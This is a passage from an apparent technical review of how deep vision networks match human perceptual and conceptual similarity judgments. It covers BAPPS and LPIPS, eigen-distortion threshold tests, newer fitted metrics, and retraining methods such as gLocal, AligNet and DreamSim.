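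The dataset, BAPPS, has two parts. About 350,000 judgments concern distortions the researchers created. They used 20 ordinary operations, such as blur, noise, colour shifts, warping and JPEG compression, and 308 combinations of two operations in sequence. They also trained 96 small networks to rebuild damaged images, and the rebuilt images had flaws typical of network outputs. The other 134,500 judgments concern the outputs of real algorithms that sharpen low-resolution images, insert extra frames into video, deblur video or colour black-and-white pictures. The researchers used these judgments only for testing.

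A network chooses the copy with the smaller distance from the original, and its score on a trial is the share of people who made the same choice. Random guessing scores 50%. The human score is the chance that two people agree, which is *p*² + (1 − *p*)² if a share *p* of people choose one copy. When four out of five people agree, the human score is 0.68, but a model that picked the majority's choice would score 0.80. A good enough model could therefore exceed the human scores of 82.6% on manufactured distortions and 69.5% on real algorithms, so they are not strict noise ceilings. They are also rough estimates, because each test item has only five judgments. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) contrasts this with up to 40 per item in PieAPP, a similar dataset.

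### Training matters more than the objective

Zhang and colleagues first scored networks without fitting them to human data. The trained networks in this table are all variants of AlexNet. The last column gives the average score over six test sets, two of manufactured distortions and four of images produced by real algorithms.

| Measure | Training | Manufactured | Real algorithms | All six sets |
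|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | None | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| Random network | None | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| K-means | Filters set by clustering image data | 74.8 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Watching | Separating moving objects in video | 73.6 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| Split-Brain | Predicting some colour channels from others | 75.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| Puzzle | Solving jigsaws made from photographs | 76.8 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
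| BiGAN | Generating images | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| AlexNet | Classifying ImageNet | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| People | | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Training clearly helps, since the random network barely beats a comparison of pixels. But the best and worst of the five training objectives are only 1.7 points apart. Clustering, which involves no task, gives half the improvement over the random network that ImageNet classification does. Architecture matters about as much as the objective, since a VGG network trained on the same classification task scores only 67.0%.

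On distortions, BiGAN and the network trained on jigsaws nearly equal the classifier, but both kinds of network did poorly on judgments of objects. BiGAN matched people less well than hand-designed features did in Peterson and colleagues' experiment, and a network trained on jigsaws was among the worst in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study. Learning which objects belong together probably helps a network little in judging blur or noise, whereas most tasks that involve real photographs teach it something about edges and textures. The networks in the object studies also differed in architecture or in the layers used, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

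Training alone leaves large gaps between networks and people in low-level vision. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025), Cai, Yin and colleagues tested 45 image encoders, not fitted to human data, on the simple patterns that vision scientists use to measure human sensitivity. People detect faint stripes most easily at a medium width, about two to four cycles per degree of visual angle. None of the encoders matched the way human sensitivity changes with stripe width, and several responded erratically as the stripes became finer. The encoders did better on masking, in which a strong background pattern hides a fainter one. DINOv2, a self-supervised network, resembled people most overall.

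### Three ways to use the judgments

Zhang and colleagues then fitted three classifiers to the judgments of manufactured distortions. They defined the distance between two patches as

d = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σ꜀ [wₗ꜀ (yₗₚ꜀ − y′ₗₚ꜀)]²

Here yₗₚ꜀ and y′ₗₚ꜀ are the responses of feature c to the two patches, at position p in layer l, after the features at each position have been scaled to unit length. Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer and wₗ꜀ is the feature's weight. Without fitting, every weight is 1.

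The first method, a linear fit, learns only these weights, 1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. The second fine-tunes the whole trained network. The third starts from random values and trains the whole network on the judgments alone. The resulting measures are known as LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), and the linear version became a standard tool.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the score on manufactured distortions and the second is the score on real algorithms.

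| Fit | SqueezeNet | AlexNet | VGG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 64.0 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 75.7 / 62.6 | 76.8 / 63.9 |
| Linear weights | 79.8 / 65.1 | 78.7 / 65.3 | 79.4 / 64.1 | 79.3 / 64.8 |
| From scratch | 79.0 / 64.3 | 80.2 / 65.2 | 80.8 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 80.0 / 64.5 | 80.6 / 64.3 | 81.4 / 64.0 | 80.7 / 64.3 |

The manufactured distortions test the fitted measures on new photographs with the same kinds of distortion used in fitting. Fine-tuning does best on this test, and the fine-tuned VGG comes within about a point of the human score. The real algorithms produce distortions outside the fitting data, and on these the order reverses. Linear weights add an average of 1.0 point, training from scratch 0.8 and fine-tuning only 0.4.

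More flexible fitting therefore reduced generalisation slightly. On the real algorithms, fine-tuning scored between 0.1 and 1.0 points below linear weights for all three networks, but it fell below the unfitted network only for AlexNet. The larger problem is that the held-out score became misleading, because fine-tuning improved VGG by 5.7 points on familiar kinds of distortion but by only 1.4 on the real algorithms. The test was also fairly mild, since the researchers had designed some of the manufactured distortions to imitate the flaws of real algorithms.

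The networks trained from scratch learned only from human judgments, yet on the real algorithms they did about as well as ImageNet classifiers with fitted weights. A fitted score near 65% is therefore weak evidence that classification training helped. The unfitted AlexNet's score of 65.0% is better evidence that it did.

The small benefit of LPIPS's learned linear weights does not always carry over to other data. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) compares LPIPS with and without these weights on other image-quality datasets. On one, the weights lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.550 to 0.542 for AlexNet and from 0.492 to 0.462 for VGG. On another, they raised it from 0.585 to 0.593 for AlexNet and from 0.573 to 0.594 for VGG.

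### Computing the most and least visible distortions

All these tests use distortions that people devised in advance. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), Berardino, Ballé and colleagues instead computed the changes to a photograph that each model predicted would be easiest and hardest to see, then measured how well people could see them.

The method starts from the model's response f(x) to an image x. If a small distortion u is added to the image, the response changes by approximately Ju, where J is the matrix of derivatives that records how much each response changes with each pixel. The squared size of that change is

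‖Ju‖² = uᵀFu, with F = JᵀJ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an ideal observer could use the model's responses to detect a small change in the image. It takes this simple form if every response has random noise of the same size.

An eigenvector of F is a direction that F stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. Among all distortions with the same total pixel energy, the eigenvector with the largest λ changes the response most, and the eigenvector with the smallest λ changes it least. The model's predicted detection threshold for an eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ.

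Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the model has two responses, 2a + b and a + 2b. Then F has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The leading eigenvector, with λ = 9, brightens both pixels equally. The trailing eigenvector, with λ = 1, brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount. The model therefore predicts that the second change must be three times as large as the first for people to notice it.

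For a real photograph, F is too large to store, but a computer can still multiply it by an image. The researchers started with random noise, multiplied it by F, rescaled the result and repeated this until the pattern stopped changing. In the two-pixel example, starting from (1, 0) gives (5, 4) and then (41, 40), which is close to equal brightening. To find the trailing eigenvector, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of F and repeated the procedure, which makes the direction that F stretches least dominate.

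They computed both distortions for six photographs and added them at various strengths. On each trial, a person saw the original and the distorted photograph for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength at which the person was right 75% of the time. A model's score is the average of

ln(threshold for the "least visible" distortion / threshold for the "most visible" one)

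If people need 20 times as much of the first as of the second, the score is about 3. A score of zero means the model's two extremes are equally visible to people. Higher scores are better, because a good model finds directions in which human sensitivity differs greatly.

### A good match to ratings, a poor match to thresholds

Berardino and colleagues fitted six models to human ratings from TID-2008, a database of pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. One was a generic four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters. Another, VGG-IQA, combined the layers of a VGG16 object classifier using 13 fitted weights. The other four were simple models of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex.

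The fullest of these, On-Off, has only 12 parameters. It filters the image with units that respond to spots brighter or darker than their surroundings. It then divides each response by the local brightness and contrast, a process called gain control, and sets negative values close to zero. The three reduced versions leave out parts of this. LGG has a single channel, LG also lacks contrast gain control, and LN has no gain control.

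The generic network did best on ratings held out from the fit, with a correlation of 0.86. VGG-IQA reached 0.84, LGG 0.83, On-Off 0.82, LG 0.74 and LN 0.66. By this standard, the deep networks were as good as the best biological models and clearly better than the simplest two.

The models ranked differently when tested against the thresholds of 19 people. On-Off, LGG and LG all did significantly better than the generic network and VGG-IQA, even though LG's correlation with the ratings had been 0.12 below the generic network's. The biological models' predictions improved as the researchers added components.

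The held-out ratings could not reveal the deep networks' failure because they covered the same kinds of distortion as the ratings used for fitting. A photograph can change in as many independent ways as it has pixels, and the 17 kinds of distortion that people rated leave out most of them. The generic network could respond strongly or weakly to these unrated changes without losing accuracy on the database. On-Off has far less freedom to do so because its structure restricts how it responds to any change.

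The number of fitted parameters cannot be the whole explanation, though, because VGG-IQA had only 13, one more than On-Off, and still failed. Its weakness must come at least partly from its features, which were learned for object classification and which weighting whole layers could not correct.

The researchers also tested six layers of VGG16, with ten participants and no fitting. The early layers predicted thresholds moderately well, and somewhat better than either fitted deep network. Deeper layers did worse, mainly because people could easily see distortions that barely changed these layers' outputs. A classifier may become insensitive to such distortions during training because they don't affect an object's name. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes to the image must have no effect on its outputs.

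An ImageNet-trained network, read at a suitable layer, predicted these thresholds better than a generic network fitted to ratings, and a model built on knowledge of physiology predicted them better than either. The evidence comes from six photographs, with two distortions per model for each photograph. A model can also be wrong about which distortions are most and least noticeable and still be useful for the distortions that ordinary software produces.

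### Later synthesised images

The two extremes cannot distinguish models that share them. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, describe a 2023 method that compares two models by finding the distortions for which the ratio of their sensitivities is largest and smallest. Their own method extends this to any number of models by finding a pair of distortions whose relative visibility varies most across the models. They used it to show differences between networks with different architectures and training, including networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. These distortions are controversial stimuli restricted to small image changes, but the researchers compared the results with human vision only by inspecting the images themselves, as viewers.

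Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues synthesised larger changes in *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025). They started with a photograph covered in heavy noise and altered it to minimise its distance from the original, according to a given measure, while keeping the pixel error fixed. With DISTS, a measure of structure and texture fitted to human ratings, the result still had obvious artifacts. The results for other established measures did too, even at much lower pixel error.

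The researchers' own measure uses a network trained only to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, and compares how that network would correct two images across a range of noise levels. It gave natural-looking images that preserved the layout of the original. This result agrees with the earlier finding that a fitted measure can predict ratings well and still treat visibly different images as similar. But the researchers again judged the images by eye and did not measure thresholds.

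### Whether newer fits generalise

In *FoMo*, Lew, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of fitted measures. They fitted the same networks to four sets of human judgments, including BAPPS, and tested them on other databases. The hardest database was PIPAL, which contains the outputs of image-restoration algorithms.

With linear weights on AlexNet, the rank correlation on PIPAL was between 0.58 and 0.62, depending on the set of judgments. The researchers also put three trainable transformer layers on top of frozen DINOv3, CLIP or MAE features. These more flexible fits reached only 0.15 to 0.34, although DINOv3, CLIP and MAE are much newer than AlexNet.

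Lew and colleagues then replaced the human judgments with computer-generated labels. They added noise to a photograph and had an image generator remove it. The more noise they added, the less the new image resembled the original, so they used the amount of noise as the label. When 28 people judged which of two pairs was more alike, the labels agreed with 90% of their individual choices. After fitting to these labels, the flexible versions' scores on PIPAL rose to between 0.63 and 0.70, and AlexNet's to 0.73.

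Flexibility alone therefore does not explain the poor generalisation, and neither does the amount of data. The DINOv3 version scored 0.67 after fitting to 10,000 generated pairs, but 0.31 after fitting to KADID-10k, a human-rated database of about the same size, even when both fits used the same ranking method. KADID-10k contains only 81 original photographs, and that lack of variety is a plausible cause. Its ratings did work well for distortions similar to its own. On TID2013, a database of mostly conventional distortions, DISTS reached 0.83 after fitting to KADID-10k and 0.69 after fitting to the generated labels.

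In *JLD* (2026), Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik fit their measure without human labels. They take features from an early layer of DINOv2 and compute how strongly each direction in that feature space affects the network's final output. The calculation uses the same kind of matrix as Berardino and colleagues' but averages it over 100 unlabelled photographs. Keeping only the 64 most influential of 384 directions raises the average correlation with human ratings on four databases from 0.77 to 0.91. This is further evidence that a trained network can have useful features in the wrong proportions, and here the correction comes from the network's later layers.

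The complete measure averages 0.93 on those four databases, against 0.90 for DISTS and 0.80 for LPIPS with VGG. But the researchers used human ratings to choose among 245 settings, and two of the databases influenced the design. On the two test sets they held out, the complete measure leads DISTS by only about 0.01. On PIPAL, DISTS does better, scoring 0.70 against 0.62 for the complete measure.

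Saini and colleagues also blame fitting for older measures performing worse on enlarged images. Doubling the resolution lowered DISTS's score on TID2013 from 0.82 to 0.72. But the score for unfitted DINOv2 features fell by a similar amount, from 0.78 to 0.66, so fitting to human data cannot be the only cause.

Some fits do carry over to BAPPS. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on judgments about particular aspects of similarity improved its BAPPS score, though it was not trained on BAPPS. In *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two CLIP networks on several kinds of perceptual judgment, excluding BAPPS, and the networks' BAPPS scores rose from 68.6% to 69.9% and from 64.2% to 68.1%. Researchers still use BAPPS, for instance to score networks trained on mixed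 objectives in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

The same fine-tuning made the two networks worse at a less closely related task, grouping objects by category. Their scores on odd-one-out triplets with answers based on category labels rather than human judgments fell from 71.3% to 61.9% and from 65.8% to 53.7%. DreamSim showed a similar trade-off.

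## Retraining networks on human similarity judgments

Researchers have added nonlinear layers on top of trained networks, or changed the weights inside them, to match human judgments more closely than a linear fit allows. The resulting scores are weak evidence about the original training objective, but they can show whether geometry learned from one kind of judgment carries over to other kinds. Researchers can also check what else the retraining changes in the network.

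### Rocks and birds

To test a theory of how people learn categories, psychologists need to know how similar the objects in them seem to people. In *Using Deep-Learning Representations of Complex Natural Stimuli as Input to Psychological Models*, Sanders and Nosofsky (2018) worked with 360 photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories. Nosofsky's group had already used people's similarity judgments to place each rock on eight dimensions. Doing the same for many more photographs would have been impractical, because 360 pictures already make 64,620 pairs. So the researchers trained a network to predict a rock's position on these dimensions from its picture.

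The researchers replaced the top of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with two new layers of 256 units. These units set negative values to zero, which makes the mapping nonlinear. The researchers first trained only the new layers, then adjusted all the network's weights slightly. They averaged the predictions of ten such networks.

On 90 photographs left out of the training, the predictions accounted for 77% of the variance in the rocks' positions. They were most accurate for lightness and strength of colour, and least accurate for roughness and shape. These photographs showed the same 30 kinds of rock as the training photographs.

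The researchers also tested whether the network's coordinates could predict category learning. They collected another 120 photographs of the same kinds of rock, and 125 people learned to sort some of them into ten categories. The researchers then put the coordinates into a standard model in which people classify an object by its similarity to examples they remember. With two adjustable parameters, the model explained 97% of the variation in average accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because there were only six averages (familiar and new rocks in each of three groups of categories). Still, it shows that coordinates learned from similarity judgments can help predict how people learn categories.

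Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, kept to linear fits but gave them an unusual freedom. People had looked at a photograph of a bird, the query, and chosen which of two other photographs was more like it. The researchers predicted the similarity of query q and reference r from their VGG-16 features:

s(q, r) = z(q)ᵀ W z(r)

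If W is not symmetric, swapping the two pictures can change their similarity. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the two birds have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarity is 1 when the first bird is the query and 0 when the second is. Human judgments sometimes show this kind of asymmetry, which a distance cannot capture because it is the same in both directions. Attarian and her colleagues suggest that people might judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea.

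The unfitted features predicted 67.8% of the choices, where guessing would give 50%. Fitting one weight per feature, the method of Peterson and colleagues, reached 78.0%, and the best fit reached 90.3%. Allowing asymmetry improved on the best symmetric fit. But the 90.3% was measured on new combinations of photographs that were also in the fitting data. Accuracy was lower on photographs left out of the fit, though the kinds of fit ranked in the same order.

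### Preserving each image's neighbours

Fitting a network to human judgments can improve its match with people but make it less useful for other purposes. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, by the same group that fitted linear maps to the THINGS judgments, examined this problem.

Contrastive training pushes the representations of different photographs apart, but once one group of pictures is far from all the others, moving that group elsewhere hardly changes the loss. The objective therefore does little to determine whether animals as a whole end up nearer to food or to furniture. Human judgments of random THINGS triplets contain this information, but a model fitted only to predict them can lose finer distinctions.

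To measure the loss, the researchers found the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in a large CLIP network. After an ordinary linear fit, only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Average accuracy also fell from 67.7% to 47.6% on few-shot learning, in which a simple classifier learns new categories from a few labelled examples, here five per category.

Their remedy, the gLocal transform, minimises a sum of three terms:

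(1 − α) L(global) + α L(local) + λ ‖W − γI‖²

The first term is the usual loss on odd-one-out choices. The last pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, as in the penalty that Avitan and Golan used two years later. The middle term protects each picture's neighbourhood:

L(local) = −average of pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

pᵢⱼ is picture j's share of picture i's similarity to all other pictures before the transformation, and qᵢⱼ is its share afterwards. The shares are computed with a softmax, which gives the closest pictures most of the total, so the loss rises mainly when a picture's close neighbours move away from it. The constant α sets the weight of this loss relative to agreement with human judgments.

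With all three terms, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The identity penalty without the middle term already preserved 73.7%, so the new term added little by this measure. Few-shot accuracy rose to 69.9%, slightly above its level before any fit. Agreement with people on THINGS was 60.05%, compared with 60.13% for the ordinary fit, so nearly all the damage from the ordinary fit was avoidable with little loss of agreement.

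The improvement was largest on tasks that depended on broad categories. In one test, a classifier had to recognise 13 broad classes, with different subclasses used for training and testing, and the CLIP network improved from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrow categories of CIFAR-100, it improved by less than a percentage point. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the transform helped with broad classes but made almost no difference on the other few-shot tasks. The researchers suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects.

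They also fitted the transform to deliberately wrong answers, replacing each person's choice with an object that person had not chosen. This either left the features unchanged or made few-shot learning substantially worse. The benefit therefore came from the content of the human judgments rather than from transforming the features alone.

### One teacher, many students

The gLocal transform is still linear. Changing the network's own weights allows a closer fit to human judgments, but also raises the risk that the network will memorise the 1,854 THINGS photographs. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that large networks fine-tuned directly on these photographs immediately overfit and lose many of their earlier abilities.

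Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published a way round this problem in *Nature*. They use the human data to train one network, the teacher, and let it produce simulated judgments of far more photographs. The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. The researchers fit a linear map, plus a constant shift, to the frozen features of SigLIP-So400m, an image-text network. Instead of single choices, the targets are probabilities estimated by VICE, so the teacher also learns how divided people are on each triplet. Its agreement with people on THINGS rises from 44.2% to 61.7%.
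2. They apply the teacher to 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sort these into 500 clusters of similar pictures. They then draw 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and record the probabilities that the teacher's similarities give to the three possible answers.
3. They fine-tune other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. All the students' weights can change.

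The student's loss is

Σ p log(p/q) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, θ contains the student's weights, and θ₀ contains the weights it started with. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student's are all one third, the first term is 0.46. It falls to zero when the two sets agree. The second term discourages the student from moving far from its original training.

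Students trained on random triplets did clearly worse on later recognition tasks, whereas triplets based on ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those based on clusters.

### How much the human judgments contribute

A student can improve for reasons unrelated to human judgments. The teacher is larger than most of the students and learned from a huge collection of captioned images, so copying it might help even if it had not first been fitted to human judgments. The supplement to the 2024 preprint of the AligNet paper includes a control in which students copy the original teacher, without that fitting. It also includes a linear fit of each student to THINGS, with the student's weights frozen.

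The researchers tested the networks on THINGS and on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Levels has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives average percentages for five students of the same size, with the lowest and highest in brackets. One student learned by classification, one by writing captions, one by image-text matching and two by self-supervision.

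| Test | Unfitted | Copying the unfitted teacher | Linear fit | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 43.3 (34.9–51.2) | 47.7 (46.4–49.5) | 57.1 (45.5–61.5) | 61.6 (60.5–62.5) |
| Levels, coarse | 47.2 (36.1–57.4) | 53.3 (49.4–56.2) | 60.0 (41.0–68.2) | 67.3 (65.7–68.6) |
| Levels, fine | 53.9 (46.0–62.9) | 57.3 (55.3–59.8) | 54.0 (42.7–60.9) | 61.3 (60.0–62.9) |
| Levels, boundary | 84.2 (70.4–90.1) | 90.8 (88.5–92.4) | 90.3 (87.9–93.3) | 93.7 (93.1–94.0) |

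On coarse triplets, AligNet adds about 20 points to the unfitted score. Copying the unfitted teacher accounts for 6 of those points, and the other 14 depend on the human judgments. On boundary triplets, however, copying the teacher accounts for most of the improvement. This makes sense because most networks already separate categories well, and THINGS adds little information about category boundaries.

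The improvement on fine triplets is harder to explain. THINGS judgments compare different kinds of object, and the linear fit to them did not change the average score on fine triplets, yet AligNet scores 4 points above the control. The researchers suggest that combining people's broad categories with the teacher's finer distinctions produces a more human-like arrangement in general. But retraining did not change the fine-triplet score of DINOv1, a self-supervised network that already scored 62.9%.

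On coarse triplets, AligNet students exceed the 61.9% agreement among people. This does not make them more human-like than people, because networks are scored against the majority answer of five people, whereas the human figure measures how well one person matches the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal Google model that the researchers simply prompted to pick the odd one out, scored 61.3% on both coarse and fine triplets. On coarse triplets, that is higher than any unfitted student but well below the retrained ones.

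These scores reveal little about the original objective, and the classifier is the clearest example. Its accuracy on coarse triplets began at 36.1%, barely above chance. A linear fit raised this only to 41.0%, so its features seem to have held little usable information about the broad groupings. After retraining, it scored 67.7%, nearly matching the best student. Most of that match must have come from the teacher and the human judgments. A network that started with random weights and learned only from the simulated judgments did almost as well on THINGS as the retrained students.

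### Why the students become alike

Retraining nearly removes the differences between networks trained with different objectives. The five students' scores on coarse triplets spanned 21 points before retraining and 3 afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the networks' representations directly and found them much more similar after retraining. The classifier had placed pictures of lizards near some plants and fruits of similar colour and texture, and retraining moved the lizard pictures towards other animals.

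They attribute this convergence to the students' growing closer to the human arrangement of categories. But students that copied the unfitted teacher also converged, to within 7 points on coarse triplets, without any human judgments. Sharing a teacher therefore explains much of the convergence. The human judgments determine which arrangement the students converge on, but their convergence is not evidence that different training objectives lead towards human-like geometry.

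Retraining removes the differences between networks more completely than the linear fit that made it hard for Avitan and Golan to identify the right network. It can even reverse the networks' order. The largest ImageNet classifier in the retraining study had the lowest score on coarse triplets before any fitting, 35.5%, and the highest after retraining, 68.6%.

### From similar judgments to new kinds

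Levels contains new human judgments, but its photographs come from ImageNet, like those in the simulated judgments, and the task is again to find the odd one out. Other human data give a stricter test.

Peterson and colleagues' ratings differ from the data used for fitting in both task and photographs. On their mixed set, AligNet raised the five students' average correlation with people from 0.32 to 0.70. On the five single-category sets, it raised the average only from 0.38 to 0.48, and students that copied the unfitted teacher reached 0.44. The retrained networks did better on animals and automobiles, but the researchers saw no clear difference on fruits, furniture and vegetables. They suspect that THINGS contains too few examples of these. The benefit therefore carries over to a different similarity task, but mainly for comparisons involving broad categories.

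Response times provide a further test of the match to people, because the networks were not fitted to them. People take longer over triplets on which they disagree, so a human-like network should give more evenly spread probabilities for the slower triplets. On coarse triplets, the correlations between response time and this spread were below 0.2 for the unfitted networks and about 0.5 after retraining. The test is not entirely independent of the fit, however, because the teacher had learned how much people disagree about the THINGS triplets.

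The researchers also looked for pairs of pictures within one category on which an AligNet student and a student of the unfitted teacher disagreed most. They asked 49 people to rate the pairs, and the ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with the other student's. Every participant sided with AligNet on average. But the researchers told participants to rate the content and ignore superficial visual features, and the unfitted teacher's student seems to have relied on features such as colour and style. People asked about overall appearance might have answered differently.

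Judgments of distorted images come closest to an out-of-distribution test of the fit, and retraining has almost no effect on them. On the BAPPS patches, no student's score on any kind of distortion changed by more than 2 points. Most changes were small improvements, but DINOv1 became worse at judging manufactured distortions. The researchers read out the first five layers for this test, which are the layers that retraining alters least. Even so, learning to group objects by category, such as lizards with other animals, evidently does little to improve judgments of distortions such as blur.

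### Machine benchmarks

AligNet students also improved on tasks with no human similarity judgments. When a simple classifier had one labelled example per category, retraining the network helped in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image set. Control students, whose teacher had not been fitted to human judgments, did nearly as well, and Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that most of this improvement comes from the teacher and the copying procedure. The human judgments added a small but statistically reliable advantage.

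Results under distribution shift, where the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures, are stronger evidence that the human data helped. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier might learn to recognise dogs from some breeds and then be tested on others. Every student network improved on all four benchmarks, as did the teacher network when the researchers retrained it on its own simulated judgments. The teacher's gain could not have come from copying a more capable network. Some students outperformed the teacher on one benchmark.

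The shift is milder for the students than the name suggests, because BREEDS consists of ImageNet categories and the simulated judgments also use ImageNet photographs. A student had therefore already learned from the teacher that poodles resemble Dalmatians before the classifier on top of it was given any images of poodles. This is a sensible way to prepare a network for such a task, but it does not show how retraining would work for animals absent from the simulated judgments.

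Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points, and by as much as 9.5, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that computers tend to misclassify. The average improvement across six variants of the ImageNet test was 2.6 points. However, the SigLIP networks became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions such as sketches.

Larger classifiers benefited more. With ten labelled examples per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the small classifier, 6.3 for the medium one and 8.3 for the large one. Fine-tuning directly on the THINGS judgments instead made networks worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example in almost every setting the researchers tried. Despite being trained on THINGS data, these networks also matched people's judgments on THINGS less well than AligNet did.

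### DreamSim and a different set of judgments

DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is trained on human judgments of similarity at a level between object categories and simple distortions. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes the training data as about 20,000 triplets of pictures made by image generators, varying in layout, pose and content, with human decisions about which pictures are more alike. DreamSim combines features from several networks, fine-tunes them on these decisions, and measures the distance between two images as one minus the cosine similarity of their features.

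According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), Sundaram and colleagues found in 2024 that such fine-tuning also helped networks count objects, find other pictures of the same object, and segment images, which means marking the pixels that belong to each thing. These are all machine benchmarks that depend on where things are or on details of the individual object.

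Perceptual fine-tuning appears to make networks worse at grouping objects by category, however. DreamSim did worse than networks without such fine-tuning on the label-based triplets that Ghazanfari and colleagues used. AligNet shows nearly the opposite pattern, with the most improvement on broad categories. Each set of judgments seems to strengthen the distinctions people made when giving them, and to help most with tasks that need the same distinctions, but neither makes a network more human-like in general.

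*Beginning with You* (2025) adds to this evidence with experiments that used the DreamSim triplets (NIGHTS) at the start of an image-text network's training instead of afterwards. The rest of the training therefore started from a human-like arrangement. Performance improved most on benchmarks whose objects overlapped with those in the triplets. The gLocal researchers had already suggested that contrastive networks may inherit their large-scale arrangement from their initial weights, which would make the start of training a natural time to introduce a human-like one.

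Some evidence suggests that DreamSim also generalizes to new human data. It improved the agreement between Chong and colleagues' brain models and their participants, and *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* reports that networks fine-tuned in this way make it easier to work out from brain recordings what a person is looking at.

### The case for a model that does not explain

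None of these networks can explain why human representations take the form they do. If a retrained network places lizards with other animals, it does so because people did in the data. If people had grouped objects by colour, the same training would have pushed the network towards grouping them by colour.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a network's match to human judgments comes from its training objective or from fitting to human data. Attarian and colleagues point out that a network close enough to human judgment could replace people in searches for the best way to teach something, which might otherwise need thousands of participants. Sanders and Nosofsky needed coordinates for new rocks to test a theory of category learning, and accurate coordinates serve that purpose whatever their source. The network is then used only to measure the objects, and the explanation comes from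 the psychological theory.

However, a stand-in is reliable only for the kinds of judgment on which researchers have checked it. An AligNet student would be a reasonable substitute for people sorting a varied collection of objects, but a doubtful one for people comparing pieces of fruit. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks ignore context and differences between individuals and cultures. They add that engineers may not want a perfect match, since human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions.

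The retrained students arrange pictures by breed, by kind of animal and by living or non-living thing, although nothing in their architecture is hierarchical. This is good evidence that such networks can hold a human-like hierarchy of concepts, although critics have long argued that neural networks cannot organise knowledge hierarchically. It is weaker evidence that the hierarchy can emerge without explicit training, because both the clusters and the teacher's probabilities already contained it. The unfitted students could have held the same hierarchy, but their original objectives had not been enough to produce it.

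## Training on a handful of broad categories: changing only how fine the labels are

Changing a network's training labels influences how it arranges pictures less directly than retraining it on human judgments of which pictures are alike. ImageNet's 1,000 labels contain no information about which categories are alike. Broader labels add some, for example by grouping leopards with jaguars but not with teapots.

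Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 classes. They kept the architecture, photographs and training recipe the same and changed only the labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues had already found that objectives and training data matter more than size or architecture, but they studied networks that other people had trained in various ways.

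### Turning a network's features into labels

Most of the labels came from a source network that was already trained. Mehta and Bonner ran 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through it, scaled each feature vector to unit length and found the principal components. A photograph's score on component j is

zᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − μ) · vⱼ

where xᵢ is the vector for photograph i, μ is the average vector and vⱼ is the direction of the component. The researchers split the photographs at the median score, giving a 1 to those above it and a 0 to the rest. The first component therefore produces two classes, the first two produce four, and the first n produce 2ⁿ. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second gets the bits 101, which is 5 in binary, so it goes into class 5 of the eight classes numbered 0 to 7.

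Each split divides the whole collection in half, but the resulting classes differ in size because the researchers did not recompute the medians within each class. When CLIP was the source, the eight classes ranged from about 94,000 to 221,000 photographs.

Some of the components are easy to interpret. CLIP's first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and its second separates big cats from fruit on branches. AlexNet's first component separates colourful natural scenes from colourless manufactured objects.

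The new networks started from random weights and learned only from the photographs and their class numbers. Most had an architecture like AlexNet's, and only the size of the output layer changed with the number of classes. The researchers trained three networks on each set of labels and three more on the original 1,000 categories.

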